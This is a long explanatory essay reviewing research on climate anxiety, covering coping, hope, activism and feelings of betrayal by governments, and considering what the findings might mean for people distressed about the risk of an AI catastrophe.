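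Whether anxiety is useful to Anna and Ben depends mainly on what each of them can do. *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* attributes worry to two judgements, that a situation is potentially harmful and that it is uncertain whether one can cope with it. Ben's higher estimate affects the first, but practical anxiety also requires an open decision. Suppose Anna is choosing between a job in AI safety and one in banking, while Ben is retired and has already written to his member of parliament. Anxiety may help Anna choose well, but is more likely to leave Ben going over the same thoughts. If they swapped circumstances but kept their estimates, anxiety would be more useful to Ben.

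The value of acting does not always depend on the starting probability either. If Anna's work lowered the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, it would save the same number of lives on average whether the risk started at 5% or 70%. If it instead removed a millionth of the existing risk, it would save 14 times as many lives on average at 70% as at 5%.

This also helps to distinguish practical anxiety from something that only looks like it. Practical anxiety leads people to gather information, as the literature graduate on the forum was doing. But more information helps with a decision only if it could change that decision. If Anna would take the job in AI safety whether the chance of catastrophe was 5% or 70%, another evening of reading forecasts cannot improve her choice.

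Whether Anna or Ben has a disorder does not depend on the probability of catastrophe. If Anna has slept badly for months and can no longer concentrate at work, while Ben sleeps well and sees his friends, Anna is the one who needs help, even though her estimate is much lower. A therapist could help her sleep without deciding which of them is right about AI.

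## Whether anxiety leads to action and whether action relieves anxiety

People with climate anxiety often hear that they should do something about the climate. This advice combines two claims, that anxiety moves people to act and that acting makes them less anxious. A survey that questions people once cannot establish either. If anxious people campaign more, their anxiety may have led them to campaign, but campaigning may also have made them anxious. If it did, the advice could do harm.

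### What anxious people do more of

Clara Kühner and colleagues combined studies of climate anxiety in a 2025 meta-analysis. A press release about it, idw's *Study* (2025), reports that people with more climate anxiety tended to do more for the environment, alone and with others, and to support climate policies more. They also tended to have lower wellbeing. According to Carbon Brief's *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*, the researchers counted feelings of "anxiety and/or worry", so the result may reflect ordinary worry more than severe anxiety.

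Hempel and colleagues looked more closely at the kind of action. Their German survey also covered:

- 21 personal behaviours with a large effect on carbon emissions, such as how far people drive and how warm they keep their homes in winter
- support for 12 climate policies, such as limiting farm subsidies to climate-friendly farms
- 11 kinds of political participation, such as signing petitions

Climate anxiety had a strong correlation with political participation, but no significant correlation with personal behaviour or support for policies.

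Hempel and colleagues assumed that a general readiness to act on climate change influences all three kinds of action, and used a statistical model to separate this readiness from what was particular to each kind. Climate anxiety was unrelated to general readiness but correlated with the part of political participation that general readiness did not explain. So among people who are equally ready to act overall, the more anxious ones probably sign more petitions but do not drive less.

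The lack of a link with personal behaviour is less certain. Once the model had removed general readiness, its measure of personal behaviour had a reliability of only 0.18, against 0.64 for political participation. Hempel and colleagues argue that researchers can still interpret a model like theirs when reliability is low, but that the estimate is less precise. Other studies have found a link. *Social support as coping mechanism* calls the research contradictory and cites a study in which climate anxiety accounted for 32% of the variation in environmental behaviour. Hempel and colleagues point out that earlier studies often asked about easy habits such as recycling, which is much easier for a tenant than insulating the building.

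Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries, most of them students. Their questions about action mainly covered everyday habits, including saving energy at home and avoiding food waste, but they also asked whether people had attended a climate protest in the past year. Their anxiety questions covered feelings, such as being tense or terrified, but not whether anxiety impaired daily functioning.

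| What climate anxiety went with | Countries with a significant link | Size of the link overall |
|---|---|---|
| More everyday environmental behaviour | 24 or 25 (the paper gives both figures) | 0.17 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of anxiety |
| Attending a climate protest | 12 | Odds 28% higher for each extra point of anxiety |
| Lower mental wellbeing | 31 | 0.24 points on a six-point scale for each extra point of anxiety |

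The protest figure reflects a small difference in absolute terms. In a typical country, a person with average anxiety had about a 10% chance of having attended a protest, compared with about 12% for someone one point more anxious.

Anxiety and action were more closely linked in richer countries. Ogunbode and colleagues suggest that people in poorer countries may lack the money, political freedom or opportunity to act on their feelings. The questions may also have suited them less well, since not flying is a poor measure of climate action among people who could never afford to fly. But the link between anxiety and lower wellbeing was no weaker in poorer countries. Climate anxiety may therefore harm people even where it rarely leads to action.

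### Whether the anxiety came first

Longitudinal studies give some evidence about whether anxiety or action comes first. Sciberras and Fernando (2022) used data from a national study in which 2,244 young Australians rated their worry about climate change at four points between the ages of 10 and 19. About 13% were very worried throughout, and 24% became more worried as they grew up. At 18 or 19, both groups engaged more with news and politics than people whose worry had stayed moderate, but only the persistently worried group had more symptoms of depression.

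The worry came before the measured engagement, but the researchers measured engagement only at the end, so some of the worried 12-year-olds may already have been following the news and worrying because of it. Sciberras and Fernando said in a podcast by the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health (ACAMH) that their data could not show whether engagement relieves worry or makes it worse. They suspect that many in the persistently worried group were anxious about other things too, which would explain the depression.

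Hempel and colleagues cite a longitudinal study which found that climate worry led to activism and that activism also led to worry, though less strongly. This supports the claim that distress moves people to act, but also suggests that acting can add to their distress.

Making people's feelings stronger does not reliably make them act, at least in the short term. In one experiment, participants who deliberately deepened their feelings while learning about climate change felt worse but were not significantly more willing to do something for the environment. A few minutes of strong feeling may have different effects from years of anxiety.

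### Whether anxiety paralyses people

Some psychologists fear that climate anxiety paralyses people, stopping them from doing things they would otherwise do. The best evidence of this would be that the same people did less after becoming more anxious. Weaker evidence would be that action increased with anxiety up to a point and then fell among the most anxious. Inactivity alone is not evidence of paralysis, because many people who do nothing about the climate are not very concerned about it.

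Hempel and colleagues found no sign of paralysis in the general population. They measured fatigue by asking whether people's motivation to fight climate change was fading and whether they had heard enough about the subject. The answers were unrelated to climate anxiety. More anxious people also said they found it slightly easier to cut their emissions. But very few people in the sample had severe anxiety. If anxiety motivated most people and paralysed the worst-affected 2%, a correlation across the whole sample would barely show it.

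*Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022) looked at people who were more distressed. Of the 284 American students surveyed, 47 had relatively high climate anxiety as well as probable depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Thirty-seven of these answered open questions about their worries and what they did about them. They mostly described individual actions (one listed ranting about capitalism online and "drinking oat milk instead of dairy") and wrote less about collective actions than other students did.

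Schwartz and colleagues describe this as paralysis, but there are other explanations. Depression alone can make people less active. The survey also took place during the pandemic, and one student who wanted to join a climate group lacked the opportunity because it was hard to meet people. In the full sample, students with more climate anxiety reported *more* activism (a correlation of almost 0.5), which is the opposite of what paralysis would produce.

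The manuscript *Climate anxiety as a threat to adaptation* concludes that climate anxiety can impede daily life and adaptation to climate change in many people, but adds that longitudinal studies and experiments need to confirm this. People whose anxiety disrupts their daily life may still act on the climate, as when a campaigner sleeps badly for months but keeps organising marches.

Stanley and colleagues' Australian survey comes closer to showing paralysis. People with more eco-anxiety took less collective action, but only after the researchers controlled for anger and depression about the climate. Hempel and colleagues did not control for anger. Since anxious people are often angry too, anger may be what brings many of them to protests.

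People may also stop thinking about a threat because they feel powerless. In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 15 young people in the UK who were not involved in environmental groups. Many felt powerless compared with governments and companies, and one said that "after a while, I don't really think about it that much". Such a person could score low on an anxiety scale, so researchers who looked for paralysis among the most anxious would miss them.

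### Whether collective action protects against depression

Schwartz and colleagues also tested the buffering hypothesis that taking action weakens the link between climate anxiety and poor mental health. In late 2020, they recruited students aged 18 to 35 through a psychology department, emails and social media. About four in five were women.

| What they measured | How | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
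| Climate anxiety | The Climate Anxiety Scale, with separate scores for cognitive-emotional and functional impairment | 1 to 5 |
| Individual action | Five statements, such as "I recycle" | 1 to 5 |
| Collective action | 18 questions about activities such as joining protests and organising petitions in the year before the pandemic | 0 to 4 |
| Depression | Eight questions about symptoms in the past two weeks | 0 to 24 |
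| General anxiety | Seven questions about symptoms in the past two weeks | 0 to 21 |

Students with more cognitive-emotional impairment from climate change, such as crying or poor concentration, tended to be more depressed. The strength of this link depended on how much collective action they took.

| Collective action | Extra points of depression for each extra point of cognitive-emotional impairment |
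|---|---|
| Low (a score of about 0.5) | 3.33 |
| Average (1.3) | 2.12 |
| High (about 2.1) | 0.90 |

The last figure was not significantly different from zero, so climate anxiety had no clear link with depression among the more active students. "High" is relative, since a score of 2.1 is only about the middle of the scale.

Statisticians call this moderation because collective action changes the strength of the link between two other variables. Suppose four groups of equal size have these average depression scores (the numbers are invented).

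| | Low climate anxiety | High climate anxiety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely campaign | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Often campaign | 7 | 9 | 2 |

Campaigning moderates the link between climate anxiety and depression because high anxiety goes with six extra points of depression among people who rarely campaign, but only two among those who often do. Campaigners are no less depressed overall, since both rows average 8. Campaigning goes with less depression among anxious people but more among calm people. Schwartz and colleagues similarly found no significant overall link between collective action and depression, so their result does not mean that activism is good for everyone's mental health.

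Climate anxiety was just as closely linked with depression and general anxiety among students who recycled and saved energy as among those who did not. Students who took more individual action did have slightly lower general anxiety, regardless of how climate-anxious they were. But the measure of individual action was crude, because it left out much of what students said they did, such as eating less meat, and counted feeling guilty over wasted energy as an action.

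The evidence for buffering is also weak. Schwartz and colleagues tested eight combinations of two kinds of climate anxiety, two kinds of action and two mental health measures, and found a significant interaction in only one (p = 0.037). If action had no buffering effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The tests overlapped, so the true chance was probably somewhat lower, but still substantial. The interaction accounted for only 1.3% of the variation in depression. The result is a good reason to repeat the study with more people, but it isn't strong enough for a therapist to rely on.

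### Health, company or the cause

Even if other researchers replicate the result, activism may not be what protects people, because distressed people may be less able to take part, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge. Two students might be equally anxious about the climate, but one is too depressed to leave her room while the other feels well enough to go to a meeting. A survey would show that the activist is less depressed, even though the meeting had not made her less depressed.

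Alternatively, activism may help by providing company. A campaign group gives people friends and a reason to go out, and a choir might do the same. Schwartz and colleagues compare activism with behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that encourages people to become active again. In Thompson and colleagues' study, greater social connection statistically explained about 13% of the link between environmental action and later wellbeing, a modest share estimated from only 96 people. A better test would randomly assign anxious people to a climate group, a choir or a waiting list. If the choir helped as much as the climate group, that would suggest the benefit doesn't depend much on working for the climate.

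The cause would matter if people felt better because they believed their group could make a difference, a belief called collective efficacy. In *Hope and Fear*, a survey of students in Northern California, 86% agreed that collective action would help combat climate change or environmental damage, and 57% said that addressing these problems helped them cope with their distress. But only 25% had joined a climate protest, so believing in collective action is often not enough to make people take part.

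*Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* is harder to reconcile with the idea that activism protects people. The more active group had greater collective efficacy than the less active group, but also more worry and worse mental health, so people can have confidence in their group and still struggle. The finding does not rule out buffering, because the activists might have been even worse off if they had worried as much and done nothing.

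The best causal evidence is about messages rather than activism. Thompson and colleagues cite experiments by Benoit and colleagues in which climate content made people more anxious and less hopeful when it gave them nothing to do, while messages about taking action had a protective effect. This suggests that news about a threat is less distressing when it comes with a practical response, but it doesn't show that years of campaigning would be good for people.

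### A year among activists, and burnout

Thompson and colleagues followed 241 people aged 16 to 35 in the UK, of whom 151 were environmental activists or volunteers and 90 came from the general population. All completed a survey at the start of 2024, and the researchers invited them to complete two more, six and twelve months later. The table shows how the activists and volunteers compared with the others at each point, after adjusting for their starting scores.

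| Measure | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Higher | Higher |
| General depression and anxiety symptoms | Lower | No clear difference |
| Distress about the climate | Higher | No clear difference |
| Interference of that distress with daily life | No clear difference | Lower |
| Social connection | Higher | No clear difference |

After six months, the activists and volunteers were more distressed about the climate but better off in other ways. Activism would have looked harmful at that point to anyone measuring only climate distress. By the end of the year, the distress had fallen back and was interfering less with their lives.

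The study does not show what happens when an anxious person first joins a group, because the participants were already active when it began. The timing may also explain part of the rise in distress. The second survey took place in the summer of the hottest year on record, when British courts were giving some activists long prison sentences. The rise occurred mainly among activists rather than volunteers, which fits this explanation.

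Only 127 people completed the final survey. Activists who burn out, becoming exhausted and unmotivated after prolonged strain, may stop campaigning and ignore researchers' emails, which would make the remaining participants look healthier than activists in general. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for initial differences between people who stayed in the study and those who dropped out, but this could not correct for burnout that developed later.

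Burnout came up when eight activists and volunteers described their experiences, six in a group discussion and two in journals. They also described ridicule, frustration and the sense of never doing enough. One dealt with the strain by throwing themselves into the work and then cutting themselves off from it completely. Another found that as people became more involved, their dread and anger "start to fade a little bit" and a sense of community took their place. These accounts show that burnout happens, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

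Schwartz and colleagues cite research suggesting that activists may become more distressed when a campaign fails. *Examining the relationship between ecological anxiety and pro-environmental behavior* describes a similar argument, that taking action is not enough to protect people's wellbeing when a problem is too big for them to solve alone. Both points matter for AI, where most people have even less influence than they do over climate change.

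### Who can affect the risk from AI

No one appears to have done a study like Schwartz's or Thompson's with people who work on AI safety or protest against AI companies. Their experience may differ from that of climate activists because they have different ways of affecting the outcome.

| | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the outcome | Governments, large companies and, to a tiny extent, almost everyone | Mainly a few AI companies, their staff and the governments that could regulate them |
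| Effect of personal consumption | Tiny but direct | Almost none, apart from the money it brings the companies |
| Signs of progress | Lower emissions, new wind farms | New laws and company commitments, whose effect on the risk is hard to measure |
| Result of partial success | Less warming | A lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly |

Having few decision-makers could make collective action on AI more effective, since a law that binds a handful of companies may do more than a campaign to change the habits of millions of people. But most people have no access to those decision-makers. One company's restraint may also achieve little if its competitors carry on, whereas a country that cuts its emissions prevents a little warming even if other countries don't cut theirs.

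People who fear AI have no equivalent of recycling, but this may matter less than it seems. Individual action did not buffer the link between climate anxiety and depression in Schwartz and colleagues' study, and the strongest link Hempel and colleagues found was with politics. If the same is true of AI, giving up chatbots would do little to relieve a person's fear, and joining a campaign might do more. But some participants in Thompson and colleagues' discussions saw small actions as a first step towards bigger ones, and AI offers few such steps.

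Opportunities to campaign are also limited. Ogunbode and colleagues found that climate anxiety was less closely linked with action in poorer countries but was still associated with lower wellbeing. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and lives far from any campaign group may similarly be distressed without an obvious way to act, even in a rich country. This is only an analogy, because national differences in climate anxiety could have many causes unrelated to AI.

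People who work on AI safety have more influence than most, but they also face the threat every day. If Anna takes the AI safety job instead of the banking one, she will gain colleagues who understand her fear and perhaps some influence over the risk, but she will also spend her working hours reading about how AI could go wrong. The climate activist who coped by regularly cutting themselves off would find that harder if the cause were also their job.

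Progress on AI safety is hard to see, which may weaken collective efficacy. Climate campaigners can point to a closed coal plant and estimate how much carbon dioxide it would have produced. Campaigners who get an AI safety law passed may never know whether it prevented anything, so the victory might not calm them, even if they expected it to.

### Local votes on data centres

Campaigns against data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, have produced visible victories. In November 2026, American opponents won local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction.

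These votes show that ordinary people can organise against AI companies' plans and win. Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and pollution, so the votes are not evidence that fear of extinction leads to action. They also do not show whether campaigning or winning made anyone less anxious.

A resident who feared extinction could have joined one of these campaigns and gained companionship and a success to celebrate. But the developer might build the data centre in another county, leaving the risk of catastrophe much as it was. Researchers could survey such residents before and after a vote. If they felt better after winning even though they thought the risk was unchanged, companionship or success would be a more likely explanation than relief that the danger had fallen. If they enjoyed the victory but were just as frightened a month later, local campaigns would probably be a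 poor remedy for distress about AI catastrophe.

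## Hope and ways of coping among young people

Young people can cope with climate change by acting against it, by putting it out of mind, or by looking for reasons to keep going while still taking it seriously. The Swedish researcher Maria Ojala has compared these responses in children and adolescents. The young people who do the most for the environment do not always feel best.

### Three ways of coping

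Ojala builds on a 1984 theory by the psychologists Lazarus and Folkman, who defined coping as the things people think or do to manage a demand or threat. These efforts count as coping whether or not they work, so avoiding a problem is also coping. Problem-focused coping means trying to solve the problem. Emotion-focused coping means trying to get rid of the unpleasant feelings, for example by denying the problem or distancing oneself from it.

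With everyday troubles, problem-focused coping usually goes with better wellbeing and emotion-focused coping with worse, at least in the long run. But denial can help for a short time after a sudden death, and people who try to solve a problem they can't control can become more distressed.

Folkman later described meaning-focused coping, in which a person acknowledges the threat but sustains positive feelings through reappraisal, trust and purpose. It matters most when a problem demands effort but nobody can remove it soon, or at all, as when someone cares for a dying partner. Ojala argues that climate change is similar, because no one can solve it quickly or alone.

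Suppose three Swedish 14-year-olds read the same news story about a heatwave that killed hundreds of people in southern Europe.

- Maja looks up what someone her age can do about emissions and asks her parents to take the train on holiday. This is problem-focused coping.
- Oskar tells himself that journalists exaggerate and that Sweden could do with warmer summers. This is emotion-focused coping, in the form of playing the threat down.
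- Elin is upset, but reminds herself that far more people take climate change seriously than when her parents were young, and that many scientists are working on it. This is meaning-focused coping.

Maja could also think what Elin thinks, and Ojala's results suggest that she might feel better if she did.

### What went with wellbeing and what went with action

In *How do children cope with global climate change?*, Ojala (2012) surveyed 293 12-year-olds in central Sweden in late 2009. The children rated how well 15 statements described what they did or thought when something reminded them of climate change. The statements included "I search for information about what I as a child can do", "I think that the problem is exaggerated" and "I trust scientists to come up with a solution in the future". The answers formed three factors that matched the three strategies. The table shows how each factor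 correlated with Ojala's other measures.

| | Problem-focused | Playing the threat down | Meaning-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental behaviour, such as cycling to school | 0.70 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| Belief that they could help, alone or with others | 0.51 | −0.39 | 0.43 |
| Optimism about climate change | 0.18 | No clear link | 0.61 |
| Anxious and depressed feelings in the past week | 0.19 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
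| Happy feelings in the past week | No clear link | No clear link | 0.13 |
| Life satisfaction | No clear link | No clear link | 0.22 |

Meaning-focused coping was the only strategy associated with both more environmental behaviour and better wellbeing, but its links with wellbeing were weak. The strongest, with life satisfaction, accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of the strongest correlations in the table also arise partly because the questions were similar. For example, trusting scientists to find a solution is close to thinking "we will solve the climate problem in the future", which was one of the optimism items.

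Children who used more problem-focused coping also worried more about climate change. Once Ojala controlled for this worry, they were no more anxious or depressed than other children. Looking for solutions may have made them worry more, or children who were already anxious may have worried more about the climate and looked for solutions because of that worry.

Meaning-focused coping seemed to weaken the link between problem-focused coping and low mood. The standardised slope between the two, where zero means no link, was 0.44 among children who used little meaning-focused coping and a statistically non-significant 0.10 among those who used a lot. Optimism about climate change had a similar effect. The interaction with meaning-focused coping accounted for about 4% of the variation in anxious and depressed feelings and was very unlikely to be due to chance. That makes the evidence stronger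 than Schwartz and colleagues' evidence that collective action protects against depression. But a secure home could make a child both more trusting and less anxious, and a single survey cannot rule that out.

In *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, Ojala (2013) found the same three strategies among 321 Swedish adolescents. Problem-focused coping was again associated with more environmental behaviour and more negative feelings, and worry again explained the negative feelings. Meaning-focused coping was associated with better wellbeing, more optimism and more environmental behaviour. Its link with behaviour remained after Ojala controlled for gender and values.

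### Later tests of the three strategies

An experiment gives better evidence about causes. Dreissigacker, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying coping strategies that regulate negative climate emotions without reducing pro-environmental behavior*, showed 313 people a film that stirred up negative feelings about the climate. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use meaning-focused coping, accept their emotions or distract themselves. Distraction reduced negative feelings most in the short term, but people in the meaning-focused group were more likely to do a task for the environment that took real time and effort. Everyone used one of the three strategies, so the experiment cannot show whether meaning-focused coping made people more willing to act or the other two made them less willing. It also did not test the effects of using meaning-focused coping for years.

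Surveys outside Sweden give mixed support. In *The Emergence of Ecological Consciousness* (2025), a survey of 1,825 Canadian university students, meaning-focused coping appeared to weaken the link between climate worry and poor mental health, but problem-focused coping alone did not. However, *Psychometric properties of an Adapted Climate Change Coping Scale* (2025) found that among Canadian adolescents, every kind of coping, including downplaying the threat, was associated with higher wellbeing.

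Zauner, Urbild and colleagues (2026), in *Coping with the climate crisis*, found a sharper conflict between easing distress and helping the environment. They surveyed 3,765 people in nationally representative samples from the US, the UK, Australia and South Africa, and in three of the samples they categorized people's own descriptions of how they coped. People who used meaning-focused coping reported less impairment than those who used problem-focused coping, but people who disengaged, for instance by avoiding the subject, reported the least. Those who disengaged also did less for the environment and had lower general wellbeing and life satisfaction, so disengaging may spare people climate distress without making their lives better. People who believed in their own ability to help the environment reported more impairment, although Zauner and colleagues had expected them to cope better with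 distress.

What a person worries about may matter too. In *Climate-change worry among two cohorts of late adolescents*, Wullenkord and Ojala (2023) compared worry about the wider world (macro worry) with worry about oneself and people close by (micro worry). Macro worry was more strongly linked to environmental behaviour, while micro worry was more strongly linked to wellbeing. Meaning-focused coping and optimism protected worried adolescents from pessimism only in some cases.

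### Constructive hope and hope based on denial

Elin and Oskar might both say they feel hopeful about the climate. Ojala separated the two kinds of hope by asking young people where their hope came from. *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary from the environmental educators' association NAAEE, describes two surveys that Ojala published in 2012, one of 723 Swedish teenagers and one of 381 young adults.

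Constructive hope comes from facing the problem and seeing ways to affect it. Ojala measured three sources of it: positive reappraisal, trust in others such as environmental organisations and the developers of new technology, and trust in one's own influence. Ojala separately measured hope based on denial, the belief that climate change is not serious. In both surveys, people with more constructive hope saved more energy at home, and people with more denial-based hope saved less. The link with constructive hope remained after Ojala controlled for denial, values, knowledge, gender and social influence. But the surveys could not show whether hope led people to save energy or saving energy made them hopeful.

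Hope can go with more or less engagement with climate change, depending on what the hope is based on. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) combined 46 studies to test the common objection that hope, which some critics call "hopium", makes people complacent. Engagement included both taking action and supporting policies. Hope about being able to act correlated with engagement at 0.40, hope based on denial at −0.40, and hope about climate change in general at only 0.13. A survey that only asks people whether they are hopeful therefore mixes kinds of hope that correlate with engagement in opposite directions.

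In the experiments, hopeful messages increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations on average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical person who saw such a message would be more engaged than about 53% of those who did not. This counts against the objection that hope makes people complacent, but it gives campaigners little reason to expect much from hopeful messages. However, complacency might take weeks to develop, and only three of the 24 experimental studies measured engagement later on.

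Even naive optimism, the assumption that someone will probably solve the problem, may not make people passive. *Considering the role of behaviors in sustainability and climate change education* links it with more environmental behaviour, unlike scepticism and denial.

### When hope puts the burden on children

An adult who tells a class of 12-year-olds that their generation will fix the climate offers them hope but also gives them a task they cannot do. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* warns that problem-focused coping can exaggerate a child's personal responsibility and lead to guilt or burnout.

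Salla Veijonaho's doctoral research, described in the University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*, supports this warning. Veijonaho followed adolescents for up to three years. When they did more for the environment than was usual for them, they later became more distressed, and when they were more distressed than usual, they did less a year later. Veijonaho suggests that taking action can show young people how large the problem is and make them feel too responsible for it.

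Adolescents who were hopeful and trusted society, by contrast, took more action when their distress rose, and acting did not add to their distress. This is some of the best evidence for Ojala's account, because comparing people with themselves over time removes the effect of stable differences such as temperament. It does not show that giving hope to a distrustful teenager would have the same result, since hopeful teenagers may also have more support at home.

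The finding suggests that children need reasons to believe that adults are acting, and things they can do themselves. The University of Eastern Finland's *Climate-related depressive symptoms may be alleviated through action and hope* reports a similar pattern in more than 5,000 Finnish adults. Depressive and anxiety symptoms were less common among people who combined hope with action, and among those who thought society could limit climate change. Ojala also advised teachers against encouraging naive trust in politicians or scientists.

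### What could support hope about AI

Each of Ojala's three sources of constructive hope has a possible but weaker counterpart for AI. Reappraisal could start from the growing concern about the danger, as shown by the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But the statement might frighten a teenager more, because heads of AI companies signed it.

Trust is also harder with AI. A teenager can trust climate scientists without trusting oil companies, but many of the researchers best placed to make AI safe work for the companies that build it, so trusting them partly means trusting their employers. The teenager could instead trust independent researchers, regulators or campaign groups, if they believe these groups have enough influence.

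Personal influence is the weakest of the three, since AI has no equivalent of recycling. Ojala's problem-focused items cover thinking, searching for information and talking to family and friends. A child who searches for ways to prevent an AI catastrophe may find mostly forecasts of one, as the literature graduate did. If searching makes children worry, problem-focused coping could be harder on those who fear AI, though no one appears to have tested this.

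Expecting catastrophe soon removes some reasons for hope. A 15-year-old who expects it in three years, rather than 20, has no time to train as a safety researcher, but might still place hope in something faster, such as a new law or an agreement between companies. Whether this is enough depends largely on how certain the teenager is. Someone who sees a 30% chance of catastrophe within three years still thinks survival is more likely, and can reasonably hope to improve the odds. Someone who puts the chance at 99% has little room for constructive hope, and will probably find vague encouragement dishonest.

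Meaning-focused coping might still help that person. Folkman's version includes changing one's goals and drawing on one's values, and people who care for a dying partner can do both without expecting a recovery. Ojala's questionnaire items are nearly all about trust and hope for a solution, so her findings are weak evidence about people who have given up on one. Research on carers may be a better guide.

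### The same reassurance for different people

Suppose a teacher tells three 16-year-olds that serious researchers are working to make AI safe. Nadia, one of them, believes the danger is real. She looks up what the researchers are doing, learns that they have not solved the problem, and supports a campaign to give them more money. She sleeps better because she no longer thinks that everyone is ignoring the danger. The reassurance gives her constructive hope.

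Tom finds the topic unbearable. Whenever it comes up, he repeats the teacher's sentence and changes the subject. He does not know what the researchers do and avoids finding out, because he might learn that they are struggling. His hope is closer to denial because it depends on not looking at the threat. If the researchers announced that their main method had failed, Nadia would worry more, while Tom would probably look for another reason not to think about it.

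The third student, Priya, has read arguments on both sides and concluded that the danger is tiny. She would agree with an AI version of "I think that the problem is exaggerated", which would count as playing down the threat on Ojala's scale. That scoring is reasonable for climate change, where there is strong evidence against the statement. But some leading researchers would agree with the AI version, so Priya could be wrong without being in denial. A coping scale for AI would have to measure whether people avoid information about the risk, because how large they think the risk is does not show how they reached that opinion.

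Tom's way of coping may also do less harm than it would with climate change. The main argument against playing down the climate threat is that people who do so act less, but a teenager can barely affect the risk from AI, so little is lost if he doesn't act. Still, Zauner and colleagues found that people who disengaged were less satisfied with their lives, which is a reason for caution. If Tom sleeps well and enjoys seeing his friends, a parent has little reason to make him face the subject. If he is avoiding the news, his computing lessons and friends who talk about AI, the avoidance is itself a problem.

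## Feeling betrayed by governments and companies

Trust that others are dealing with climate change is one source of constructive hope, but many young people lack that trust. In the ten-country survey of 2021, 58.5% of respondents said that governments were betraying them or future generations. Hickman and colleagues argue that government failure adds to young people's distress. If so, therapy can help only partly, because people in power cause some of the distress. The same could be true of AI, where the companies building it are among those warning about it.

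### What institutional betrayal is

Institutional betrayal is harm that an institution does to people who depend on it, either by its actions or by failing to protect them. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd introduced the term in 2008, according to the University of Oregon's *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage*. Smith and Freyd's *Institutional Betrayal*, the main account of the idea, mostly uses examples of sexual violence in universities, churches and the armed forces. In one, a student reported that a football player at the University of Notre Dame had assaulted her. The example includes both a failure to act, since the campus police took two weeks to interview him, and a harmful action, since the university later refused to show her parents the records of the case.

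The people an institution harms usually trust it, but it can also betray people who only depend on it. For example, someone who expects the courts to treat them badly still needs a court to get a divorce.

Institutional betrayal differs from distrust and from moral injury, the distress people feel after doing or witnessing something that violates their core moral beliefs. Suppose a public inspectorate is responsible for the safety of a dam above a town. A resident who thinks the inspectors are lazy distrusts them, even if they are doing their job well. If the inspectors ignore a report of a crack and the dam floods the town, they have betrayed everyone who lives there, including people who had never thought about them. An inspector who certified the dam as safe despite the crack, and cannot forgive himself, may have a moral injury.

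Smith and Freyd cite evidence that betrayal makes trauma worse. In one study, female veterans who had been sexually assaulted in the military reported more health problems than those assaulted only in civilian life, even after the researchers controlled for the number of assaults. The study did not measure betrayal directly, and military life differs from civilian life in many other ways. Its participants had also been through a specific trauma, so it is weak evidence about people who are frightened by the news.

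Smith and Freyd's questionnaire asks people what an institution did, such as whether it covered up an assault, rather than how betrayed they felt. Smith and Freyd think people who depend on an institution may fail to notice its betrayal, because noticing would threaten a relationship they need. If they are right, a survey of feelings will miss some of the people an institution has harmed most. But their theory is hard to test with such a survey, because it can explain both strong feelings of betrayal and their absence.

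### What young people said about governments

Hickman and colleagues asked people about their feelings and also had them answer yes or no to nine statements of belief about governments and climate change. About 65% said that governments were failing young people, 64% that they were lying about how well their actions worked, and 31% that they could be trusted. The share who said governments were betraying "me and/or future generations" ranged from 46% in Finland to 77% in Brazil.

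Each statement began "my government is/other governments are", because the researchers wanted to capture feelings about inaction anywhere. A Finn who is satisfied with Finland's policies but angry about another country's could therefore say yes. This makes the 58.5% hard to interpret as institutional betrayal, which requires people to depend on the institution.

The wording may also explain some contradictory answers. In India, 66% said governments were betraying them or future generations and 50.5% said governments could be trusted, so at least 16% said both. Some may have had different governments in mind, while others may have said yes to every question.

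People rated from 1 to 5 how they felt when they thought about governments' responses to climate change. The researchers averaged six of these ratings (anguished, abandoned, afraid, angry, ashamed and belittled) into a betrayal scale, and four others (reassured, valued, protected and hopeful) into a reassurance scale. Betrayal averaged 2.70 and reassurance 2.22, both below the midpoint of 3. Betrayal was higher than reassurance in every country, though only slightly in Finland (2.36 against 2.30).

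The table shows how the answers about governments correlated with three signs of distress. "Negative thoughts" is the number of bleak statements a person agreed with, such as "Humanity is doomed".

| | Belief that governments are failing | Feeling betrayed | Feeling reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | 0.21 | 0.43 | No clear link |
| Negative thoughts | 0.26 | 0.47 | −0.04 |
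| Effect on daily life | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

People who worry more might both feel more betrayed and have more negative thoughts. When Hickman and colleagues held worry constant, the correlation between betrayal and negative thoughts fell from 0.47 to 0.32, so worry explains some of the link but probably not all of it.

### Whether government failure causes the distress

People answered the survey only once, so it cannot show that feeling betrayed came first. People who already think humanity is doomed may judge governments more harshly. Reading a lot of climate news could also make a person gloomier and angrier with politicians.

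The betrayal scale is also partly a measure of distress. Its six words don't include "betrayed", and the closest is probably "abandoned". "Afraid", "angry" and "ashamed" also appear in the survey's list of emotions about climate change itself. Someone who is terrified of climate change will probably feel afraid when thinking about how governments are handling it, even if they believe governments are doing their best. A correlation between this scale and bleak thoughts is therefore partly a correlation between two kinds of distress.

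People who felt more reassured by governments were more likely to report an effect on daily life (0.21), and this association was almost as strong as the one for feeling betrayed (0.25). This is odd, because if feeling betrayed disrupted people's lives, feeling reassured should be associated with less disruption. The betrayal and reassurance scales were also unrelated to each other (−0.02), although they should measure nearly opposite feelings.

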